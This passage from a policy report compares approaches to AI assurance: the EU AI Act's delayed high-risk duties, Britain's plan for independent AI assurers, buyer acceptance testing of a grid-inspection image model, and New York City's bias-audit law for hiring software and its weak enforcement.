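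A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, does not give a supplier a presumption of conformity, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act. The standard also covers how a company manages AI, whereas the Act sets requirements for each high-risk system. The grid supplier could therefore hold a valid certificate and still sell software that fails in valleys.

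Even on management, ISO/IEC 42001 only partly overlaps with the Act. The Act's quality management system must include a strategy for complying with the Act and procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. A company can use its ISO/IEC 42001 records as evidence for some of these requirements, but it has to compare them with the Act point by point. A customer should check the certificate's scope, which may cover only part of the supplier's business.

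### The case for and against delay

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. The European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for infrastructure and the other Annex III uses were due to begin. The Omnibus postponed those duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

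The main argument for delay was that companies could not sensibly prepare. The standards were missing, many national authorities were not ready, and the Commission had missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. A provider that guessed what "appropriate" accuracy meant might have had to repeat expensive tests when a standard appeared. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU businesses lobbied for a two-year pause.

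One argument against the delay is that the Act's basic requirements were already known. Suppliers could have started testing their software in a valley and recording the results without a harmonised standard. The delay also favours companies that waited over those that invested early, and it leaves people without the Act's protection for another 16 months.

For infrastructure, the exemption for existing systems may matter more than the new date. Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, but those for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 (McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*). The exemption applies to a "type and model" of system, not just to individual copies. If the grid supplier lawfully sold one copy in November 2027, it could still sell the same design in 2030 without a conformity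 assessment, and a network company that kept its copy for 15 years could use it until 2042.

This gives suppliers a reason to sell before the deadline and to avoid significant changes afterwards. Avoiding changes is a particular problem for machine learning. If summers become hotter, the supplier should retrain its model, but it may hesitate if retraining could count as a significant change and trigger every duty at once. The Commission could help by explaining which updates count as significant.

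Under the law as adopted, the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished. The Commission had originally proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards, with that date as the latest possible start.

### Is self-assessment enough for a power grid?

A supplier that assesses its own software has a financial interest in the result. It chooses the test threshold, judges whether the data is good enough and signs the declaration. Even an honest supplier may overlook what an outsider would notice, as DeepMind did in the safety case that outside reviewers examined. It also seems inconsistent to require no notified body for software that could black out a city when a face-recognition system may need one.

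In the Act's preamble, the EU's legislators explained that they limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience with product safety but less with these uses of AI. An outside assessor, or notified body, that did not understand power grids might add cost but little benefit. Requiring outside approval before there were enough competent assessors could also delay software that prevents fires.

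Defenders of self-assessment can add that national market surveillance authorities also oversee providers. These authorities can demand a system's technical file, its training data and, in some circumstances, its source code. They can order a provider to correct or withdraw a system, and breaches of the provider's duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for smaller companies). The European Union also kept infrastructure AI under national supervision when it gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of many other systems built on general-purpose models. National authorities are better placed to work with their country's energy regulator.

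These powers make it risky to sign a false declaration, but authorities will mostly use them after a system is on the market. They also do less to prevent honest mistakes, because a supplier that doesn't know its software fails in valleys has no reason to fear an inspection. An authority could find the fault by testing systems from the national register before anything goes wrong. It would need staff who understand both machine learning and power networks, and slow progress in setting up the authorities was one reason for the delay.

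Sector rules help more in some cases than in others. The European Commission's *Critical infrastructure and cybersecurity* describes an EU code for cross-border electricity flows that requires repeated assessments of cyber security risks. These could reveal that an intruder can alter the temperature readings, but not necessarily that the model misjudges sheltered lines. Britain's cyber rules have the same gap, which limits their use for AI assurance. The reply therefore works best in countries where the energy regulator also examines how well protective software performs.

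The objection is even stronger for systems that are never registered. If the supplier had wrongly concluded that its software was only an efficiency tool, it would have prepared no technical file under the Act, and the authority might not learn of the software until after a fire.

The EU can tighten the arrangement without passing a new Act. The Commission has the power to extend assessment by notified bodies to infrastructure, after considering how well internal control works and whether enough competent bodies exist. In the meantime, the network company can require an independent test in its contract with the supplier.

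## Britain's plan for a market of independent AI assurers

Anyone in Britain can offer a network company an independent test of its supplier's software, because the law does not require AI auditors to hold a qualification. Various certificates in AI assurance existed in September 2025, but none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. A customer who lacks the expertise to judge an AI system will probably find it just as hard to judge an auditor.

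The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published that month, is a plan for checking AI assurers. Commissioning an audit remains voluntary under the roadmap, the first of the four legal positions, unless the rules of a particular industry require one.

### The market and its four barriers

The UK government counted 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market and put the market's gross value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services) at about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent assurers account for a fairly small part of the market. The government also estimated that 161 assurance firms were based in the UK, which suggests that most of the 524 have their headquarters abroad.

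The government thinks the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to widespread adoption of AI. The projection therefore depends on how much companies use AI, as well as on how good the assurers are. It would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* repeats the £18.8 billion but also quotes a techUK director who says the market could grow six-fold over the next decade if the barriers are addressed, which would mean about £6 billion.

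The government identified four barriers within the assurance market: quality, skills, access to information and innovation. Customers cannot easily tell good services from bad ones, partly because the technical standards are unfinished. Assurers struggle to recruit people who understand machine learning, law and the customer's industry. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. Companies often withhold the information an assurer needs. New AI systems need new testing methods, but investors have little incentive to pay for them.

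These barriers reinforce one another. For example, an auditor who has never been allowed to see a client's training data has little chance to learn how to judge it.

### Registering people, certifying methods or accrediting firms

The government considered three ways to raise quality.

| Route | What an outside body would check | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person's skills and knowledge | Customers can recognise qualified people | It needs good training and an agreed scope |
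| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Different assurers work more consistently | It is slow and costly, and methods keep changing |
| Accreditation | A firm's competence and impartiality | Firms gain a mark of credibility | Few suitable standards exist |

If an assurance firm tested the image model from the drone example, the first route would certify the statistician who runs the test or list them on a professional register. The second would certify the firm's method of measuring how often a model misses defects. Under the third, UKAS would examine the firm.

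None of these would certify that the model finds cracks, because the government left AI product certification out of the roadmap. A registered auditor from an accredited firm could use a certified method and correctly conclude that the model was poor.

The government chose the first route because it judged the market too immature for the other two. It also thought it too early to set up a regulated professional body, so it planned to begin with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assurers need. A certificate or register could follow, probably starting with auditors. The model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets a common standard of competence for cyber security workers and recognises specialisms within the field.

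The case for starting with people is that their skills outlast any particular test. An auditor who understands statistics can switch to a better method next year, whereas a firm with a certified process may have to get it certified again. But registering individuals leaves out much of what determines the quality of an audit. Suppose a registered auditor wants to test 600 photographs, but her employer has quoted the client a price that covers only 60. The employer sets the budget and negotiates access to the model, and her registration does not bind the employer. If the register is voluntary, an auditor struck off for misconduct could keep selling audits.

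ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, welcomed the attention to independence, competence and ethics but said that how assurers do the work matters just as much. Its *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) suggests that assurers can already use ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, although whether this is enough for AI is debatable.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that the AI Security Institute help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical national infrastructure, and that UKAS certify the firms that meet them.

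The government objected to accrediting firms because assurers offer such varied services that general requirements would be hard to write. This is much less of a problem for a single, well-defined service. Requirements for firms that test image models on power lines, for example, could cover sample sizes, labelling and conflicts of interest without having to suit an auditor of recruitment software. A narrow scheme like this could run alongside a register of individuals.

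### What the government has delivered

The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium began work in June 2026, for an initial year, to lay the foundations of the profession. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it. The other members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. They have relevant expertise, but some could earn fees from whatever scheme emerges.

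According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium should spend its first year completing a skills framework, a code of ethics that covers independence, and requirements on access to information. It will also advise on data standards and the future of the profession. BCS considers a professional register a likely way for assurers to show that they follow the code. Work on the code, the skills framework and the information requirements was still under way in September 2026, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026).

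The government also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with applications opening in spring 2026. Most of that money may already be committed. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a contract notice from the science department, records an award of £10.5 million before VAT to NPL, Britain's national measurement institute, to run the new centre from April 2026 to March 2030. The department held no competition, saying there was no reasonable alternative supplier.

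IT Pro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11 million fund. If the whole contract comes out of the fund, £500,000 is left for everyone else. Some of NPL's money may reach other companies, because NPL promised details of future funding opportunities in *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*. In September, techUK was still discussing what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

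The centre addresses a real problem in comparing test results. If one assurer reports that a model misses 1% of defects and another reports 3%, customers need to know whether the difference comes from the photographs, the method or chance. Crick (2026) adds in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that they need to know how far a result applies to their own data and working practices. NPL asked for evidence by 9 October on which testing problems to tackle first, and scheduled the official launch for 10 November. Its contract requires at least three research outputs a year, a target that measures activity rather than whether tests improve.

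Britain has since changed its prime minister, and it is not entirely clear whether the new government has adopted the roadmap. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, reshuffled the cabinet on 20 July 2026, but Kanishka Narayan, who had announced the consortium in June, remained AI minister. In October, Narayan told Parliament about government testing of advanced models, cyber defence and plans for responding to incidents involving AI agents, but did not mention the roadmap (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). In a speech the same day, he promised that the government would legislate "wherever necessary" but would not rely on law alone (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

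The government appears not to have publicly confirmed or dropped the roadmap, but the work continues. The programme for the centre's launch listed a video address by Narayan and a speech by an official from the new business department, and NPL's contract runs for another three years.

### Buyers, insurers and investors

When the law doesn't require assurance, demand for it has to come from people who can refuse to do business without it. In November 2026 techUK applied this idea to essential services. Buckley (2026) argues in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* that the decision to buy an AI system is a valuable checkpoint, because most infrastructure operators buy AI instead of building it. A buyer has most influence before signing the contract, because once engineers depend on the system, the supplier can refuse an audit with less fear of losing the customer.

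Buckley also recommends assurance evidence that several customers can reuse. If ten network companies are considering the same image model, the supplier could pay for one test of it in rain and glare instead of ten. Each company would still have to check the model on its own insulators.

Insurers could also create demand for assurance. Suppose an insurer believes that the drone system has a 1 in 50 chance each year of causing a £5 million claim. The expected cost is £100,000 a year. If an audit convinced the insurer that the chance was only 1 in 100, it could lower the premium by up to £50,000, and an audit costing £30,000 could pay for itself within a year. The insurer wants an accurate audit because it pays the claims, but it has no financial reason to check for problems the policy doesn't cover, such as remote villages waiting longer for repairs.

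techUK says insurers and investors are already asking for assurance evidence. This is plausible, but techUK's members include companies that sell assurance, and techUK gives no figures for how often companies have lost insurance cover or an investment because they lacked an audit.

Buckley's paper ends with four priorities for government and regulators:

- **Visibility.** Find out where essential services use AI and who is responsible for it, and set clearer expectations for each sector and use.
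- **Evidence.** Agree when decisions that rely on AI need extra safeguards, monitor results in practice and add AI to existing systems for reporting incidents.
- **Coordination.** Publish shared expectations across regulators, so that suppliers know what evidence to prepare.
- **Purchasing and skills.** Treat procurement staff as people who make decisions about AI governance, and support training and flexible routes to certification.

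The first priority is the most urgent, because a regulator cannot set sensible expectations for systems it does not know exist. It is also the priority a voluntary market is least likely to deliver, because an operator gains little by telling others where it uses AI and may worry about helping attackers.

techUK welcomes the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but argues that it is the wrong vehicle for governing AI, and that existing sector regulators should do the job. The earlier cases partly support this. A nuclear inspector knows what a failed cooling system can do, and a cyber security law would not catch an inaccurate demand forecast. But existing regulators have very different powers. ONR can withhold consent for a risky modification, while Ofgem has so far only issued advice on AI assurance. Shared expectations would give suppliers a clearer target without giving Ofgem any new power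 to enforce it. Leaving the matter to sector regulators also suits many of techUK's members, because these regulators mostly supervise the operators and not the technology companies that supply them.

### What a network company should demand from its supplier

Suppose the network company decides to buy its image model for drone photographs instead of building one, and the supplier promises "proven, trustworthy AI" in its brochure. In March 2026 techUK brought buyers, suppliers and lawyers together to work out which questions to ask to tell real evidence from marketing language like this.

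The company could start with a "system card", a standard document in which a supplier describes its AI system. *AI Assurance for UK National Security* (2024), by CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, proposes that the card cover five subjects. The table lists demands for the drone system based on those subjects.

| Subject | What the company should ask for |
|---|---|
| Legal | Who owns the photographs, whether the supplier may train other models on them, and who pays if an error leads to a penalty |
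| Supply chain | The outside models, data and contractors involved, and advance notice of any change |
| Performance | The number of defects found and missed and of false alarms, for each type of insulator and level of light, including results from failed tests |
| Security | Red-team results and evidence that the system meets a recognised standard |
| Ethics | Whether the ranking of repairs leaves some communities waiting longer |

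For security, the company could use EN 304 223, which sets baseline requirements for developers and users of AI. Murray (2026) pointed to this standard in *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer given in June to a question about security tests in public procurement.

The supplier fills in the card itself, so the card is only first-party assurance. CETaS therefore also recommends contract clauses that require suppliers to share information. The network company should go further and reserve the right to send in an assurer of its choice, test each new version before using it, and return to the old version if the new one fails.

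It should also run its own acceptance test. Suppose the supplier promises that the model misses no more than 5% of defects. The company has photographs of 60 defects, each on a different piece of equipment, which the supplier has never seen. Demanding a perfect score would be unreasonable, because a model that misses exactly 5% would find all 60 only about 5% of the time. If the company allows up to *m* misses and the model's true miss rate is *p*, then

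probability of passing = Σ C(60, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 0 to *m*,

where C(60, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* defects the model misses.

| Misses allowed | Chance that a model missing 5% passes | Chance that a model missing 15% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 92% | 10% |

Allowing three misses protects the company well but would reject about a third of models that only just meet the supplier's promise. Allowing five is fairer to the supplier but leaves a 10% chance of accepting a model three times worse than promised. More photographs would reduce both kinds of error. The two sides should agree on the limit before the test, because afterwards each will prefer the limit that suits it. They also need a separate test on sound spans, because a model that raised an alert for every photograph would pass this one.

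A large network company can probably insist on these terms with a small drone software firm, but a global supplier that offers every customer the same contract may refuse them. If it does, the company can choose another product or limit the system to tasks where a mistake would do little harm.

### Paying the assurer

The company that hires an assurer often wants a favourable report, and may not come back if it receives a critical one. It can also hire several assurers and show customers only the most favourable report. If each audit has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a faulty model, a supplier that commissions three independent audits has about a 49% chance of obtaining at least one favourable report (1 − 0.8³).

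Defenders of the market can point out that investors find financial audits useful even though companies pay their own auditors. But those auditors work under legal duties and established standards, while the consortium's code of ethics will be voluntary. The code could still help if it required assurers to disclose who paid them and whether they knew of earlier audits.

The network company can reduce the problem by choosing and paying the assurer itself, and by making the supplier disclose every audit of the model. This works less well if the company's managers have already promised their board that the project will go ahead. For the riskiest systems, a regulator could choose the assurer, as Ofgem can for cyber security. Compulsory audits alone are not enough, as New York City found with hiring software.

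### Getting access to the system

How much an assurer can find depends on its access. An assurer that can run the image model can test it on its own photographs. To discover a flaw like the repeated photographs of the same 50 insulators, it needs the test data and the accompanying records. Access to the model's inner workings, known as white-box access, would let the assurer investigate why the model misses a particular crack.

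Suppliers have legitimate reasons to limit access, including trade secrets and security. The UK government points to a pilot of secure enclaves by the AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. A secure enclave is a protected computing environment where an assurer can test a system without taking away a copy of the model or its data. The consortium's list of what assurers need for each type of work should also help suppliers recognise normal requests and avoid handing over more than necessary.

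Neither measure helps when a supplier refuses to cooperate. Even the AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical specialists, has no legal power to demand access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and that access took 17 days to restore. A small assurance firm has far less influence than a government institute, and its best hope is a customer who will not buy without an audit.

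### Faulty tools and missing evidence

Even an independent assurer with full access can reach the wrong conclusion if its tools are poor. The government warns in its roadmap that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. The figure comes from *Risky Analysis*, a 2023 report in which the World Privacy Forum, an American research group, reviewed 18 tools from governments and international organisations. The tools included guides and frameworks as well as software. Seven of the 18 mentioned, recommended or used at least one method that the Forum considered faulty. These methods included SHAP and LIME, two popular techniques for explaining a model's answers.

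The Forum did not measure how many commercial tools in Britain are faulty, or how many people they have harmed. The percentage is also weak evidence about the wider market, because the sample had only 18 tools. But an explanation tool can still mislead an assurer. For example, it might highlight the cracked insulator in a photograph, leading the assurer to conclude that the model had recognised the crack. The model could instead be reacting to that type of insulator, and would then miss cracks in other types.

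The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that market incentives can professionalise AI assurance without formal regulation only if organisations develop shared definitions and practices (Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*). In 2026 it found limited evidence that current approaches to AI assurance are effective, and warned that many forms of AI governance still rely on self-assessment and voluntary disclosure (Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026)).

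NPL's centre could collect some of the missing evidence by giving several assurers the same AI system with known faults and counting how many each one found. Testing laboratories in other fields already compare their work in this way. If only three of ten firms noticed that the drone model's 300 test photographs showed just 50 insulators, customers would have evidence of how well each firm finds faults, which a professional register could not provide.

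## New York City's law requiring audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission audits of some hiring software. It was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers from Cornell University and the institute Data & Society. This puts assurance in the fourth legal position, because employers who use the software without an audit break the law. The auditor must also be independent, which the EU AI Act does not require for power networks.

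The city sets no standard for the software and relies on public audit results instead. In theory, job seekers will read the results and avoid employers with biased software, which gives employers a reason to choose fairer products. Researchers and state auditors have since examined how this works in practice.

### What an employer has to do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. An employer or employment agency may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer or agency must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and what the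 tool will assess.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a year without an audit could cost an employer nearly $550,000.

These duties fall on the employer, although most employers rent the software from a vendor. The vendor may commission the audit. Several employers may share one audit if each has given the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. The auditor must not have been involved in developing or using the tool, or have a significant financial interest in the employer or vendor. The city does not approve or list auditors.

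Local Law 144 does not require the software to pass the audit. Employers need not take "any specific actions based on the results", according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. An employer could publish an audit showing that its software rejects nearly every woman and still comply. The employer might well be breaking discrimination law, but other authorities enforce that.

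### The impact ratio

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply to a New York power company for apprenticeships, and its software selects 100 men and 35 women for interview. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, so the ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50, or 0.70. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. It does not prove unlawful discrimination, which can also occur at higher ratios. Local Law 144 does not mention the rule.

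Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. In a sample audit in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), women have a ratio of 0.98 and every racial group has a ratio of at least 0.84, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.79. The combined categories can therefore show a difference that doesn't appear in the separate ones. However, the software selected seven of only 17 Native American women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

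Because small groups give such unstable results, auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, such as the 17 women, who made up 0.7%. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) object that this excludes some of the groups the law is meant to protect. An auditor could reduce the problem by combining data from several employers.

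### What the ratio leaves out

Auditors can calculate the impact ratio without knowing who could do the job, because it uses only each applicant's group and whether the software selected them. The ratio therefore cannot show whether the software is valid, meaning that it measures what the job requires, or whether it is equally accurate for different groups. For example, a program that chose applicants by lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1 for every large group, but it would be useless for finding good workers.

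Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and half of each group is qualified.

| | Qualified applicants selected | Unqualified applicants selected | Total selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 72 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Women | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 80 of 200 |

The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, but a qualified man has a 72% chance of selection while a qualified woman has only a 40% chance, no better than if the software picked among the women at random.

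If the software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This comparison can miss differences among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.0. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the company interviews only those 20, it will interview no women.

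The required calculations also omit age and disability. *Null Compliance* describes a 2023 settlement with the federal employment regulator over software that automatically rejected older applicants. A bias audit limited to New York's requirements would not have detected this.

### Why a missing audit proved nothing

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students acted as job seekers and searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the documents and contacted the employers to ask about any the students had missed, which produced two more audits. *Null Compliance* reports the following totals.

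| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These numbers are low, but they do not show how many employers broke the law, because the researchers could not tell how many used software the law covers. If 20 of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city used such software, 14 audits would mean that 70% of them had published one, but if 200 did, the figure would be 7%. An employer with no published audit might not use such software, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding a poor result. The researchers called this uncertainty "null compliance".

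Much of it comes from the city's definition of "substantially". Software is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and a written test and a manager's opinion 30% each, needs an audit. If it changes the weights to one third each, it does not, although the software is the same and may reject the same people. Outsiders cannot see the weights. Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

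The published results may also be too favourable. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, if not most, fell below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have an incentive to withhold a low ratio because it could help someone sue them for discrimination, and they face a fine for withholding it only if the city finds out. If an employer saw a 1 in 100 chance of paying a full year's fines, its expected cost would be about $5,500.

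The study has limits. Its sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The researchers also saw some benefit in the law. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, and others may have looked more closely at what their software does.

### What the State Comptroller found

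The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The December 2025 report called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department mostly waited for complaints, and it received very few (Washington Legal Foundation, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Part of the reason was the city's 311 helpline. When the Comptroller's staff called it with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). But a better helpline would solve only part of the problem, because a candidate who never received a notice may not know that software was involved.

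The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving doubts about auditors' independence and methods. The department had little technical expertise, but it had not consulted the city's technology office when it judged these cases. Its review also could not identify employers that had skipped the audit, because all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published one.

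The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. But an agency that waits for complaints will see little evidence of violations that candidates cannot detect. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints, review audits more thoroughly and ask for demonstrations of the software. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. *Null Compliance* had said that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could do so and rarely did.

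The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, as well as more money, more staff and a research and analytics division (WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026)). Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The city has also ordered a study of how hiring tools affect employees. The department is now better equipped to look for missing audits, but doing so would mean reversing its earlier refusal.

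### The auditor depends on the client's data

Even an employer that obeys the law can publish an uninformative audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to examine the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The evidence comes mainly from the auditor's client, which may limit the data to one region or period if the audit summary explains why.

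Suppose the ratio for women was 0.9 until the vendor updated the software in June, and 0.6 afterwards. An audit of data from January to June would report 0.9. The summary would state the period, but few job applicants would know about the update.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for an auditing firm, suspect that the data in some published audits did not come from New York, based on the population figures. They suggest that regulators verify the data by running a small random sample of audited systems with their developers and auditors. Checking 5% of systems this way should have a modest cost and discourage employers from false reporting.

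### Other approaches in Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois takes nearly the opposite approach to New York's. Since January 2026, employers there may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, but they do not have to commission an audit, and the law leaves them to find their own evidence of compliance.

Connecticut's rules, which start in October 2027, require notices but no bias audits. But the Washington Legal Foundation explains that courts there may consider anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives an employer a reason to test its software and keep the results, whereas a New York employer that publishes a low ratio may be giving evidence to its opponents.

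### What would carry over to a licensed power company

If Ofgem wrote a similar rule into the licences of British network companies, requiring a yearly independent audit of AI that inspects power lines, the yearly renewal would help to catch drift. The rule would also usefully keep the network company responsible even if it bought the software. Publishing counts as well as rates would help too, because readers can see from "seven of 17", but not from "41%", how few cases the rate is based on.

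The impact ratio would be useful for checking decisions about customers, such as whether an AI offers repayment plans to some groups more often than others. It would not measure how many cracks an image model misses. The auditor would still depend on the client's data.

Ofgem could identify the companies covered by the rule more easily than New York can, because it knows every licence holder and could require each one to list its AI systems. New York has no list of employers that use hiring software. Ofgem would still need a tighter definition than New York's, or a company could avoid an audit by describing a control-room tool as only one of several inputs to a decision. Ofgem could not rely on complaints, because customers cannot tell when a crack has been missed, but it already uses yearly reports and inspections for cyber security.

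In New York, the department that enforces the audit rule refers discrimination claims to another agency, the Commission on Human Rights. Under a licence that required an audit, Ofgem could both receive the audit and act on it if the results showed a breach of another licence condition.

Relying on publicity, as New York does, would work poorly for a company that runs a local network. Households cannot switch networks the way job applicants can try another employer, and the company would have to keep some results secret for security reasons.
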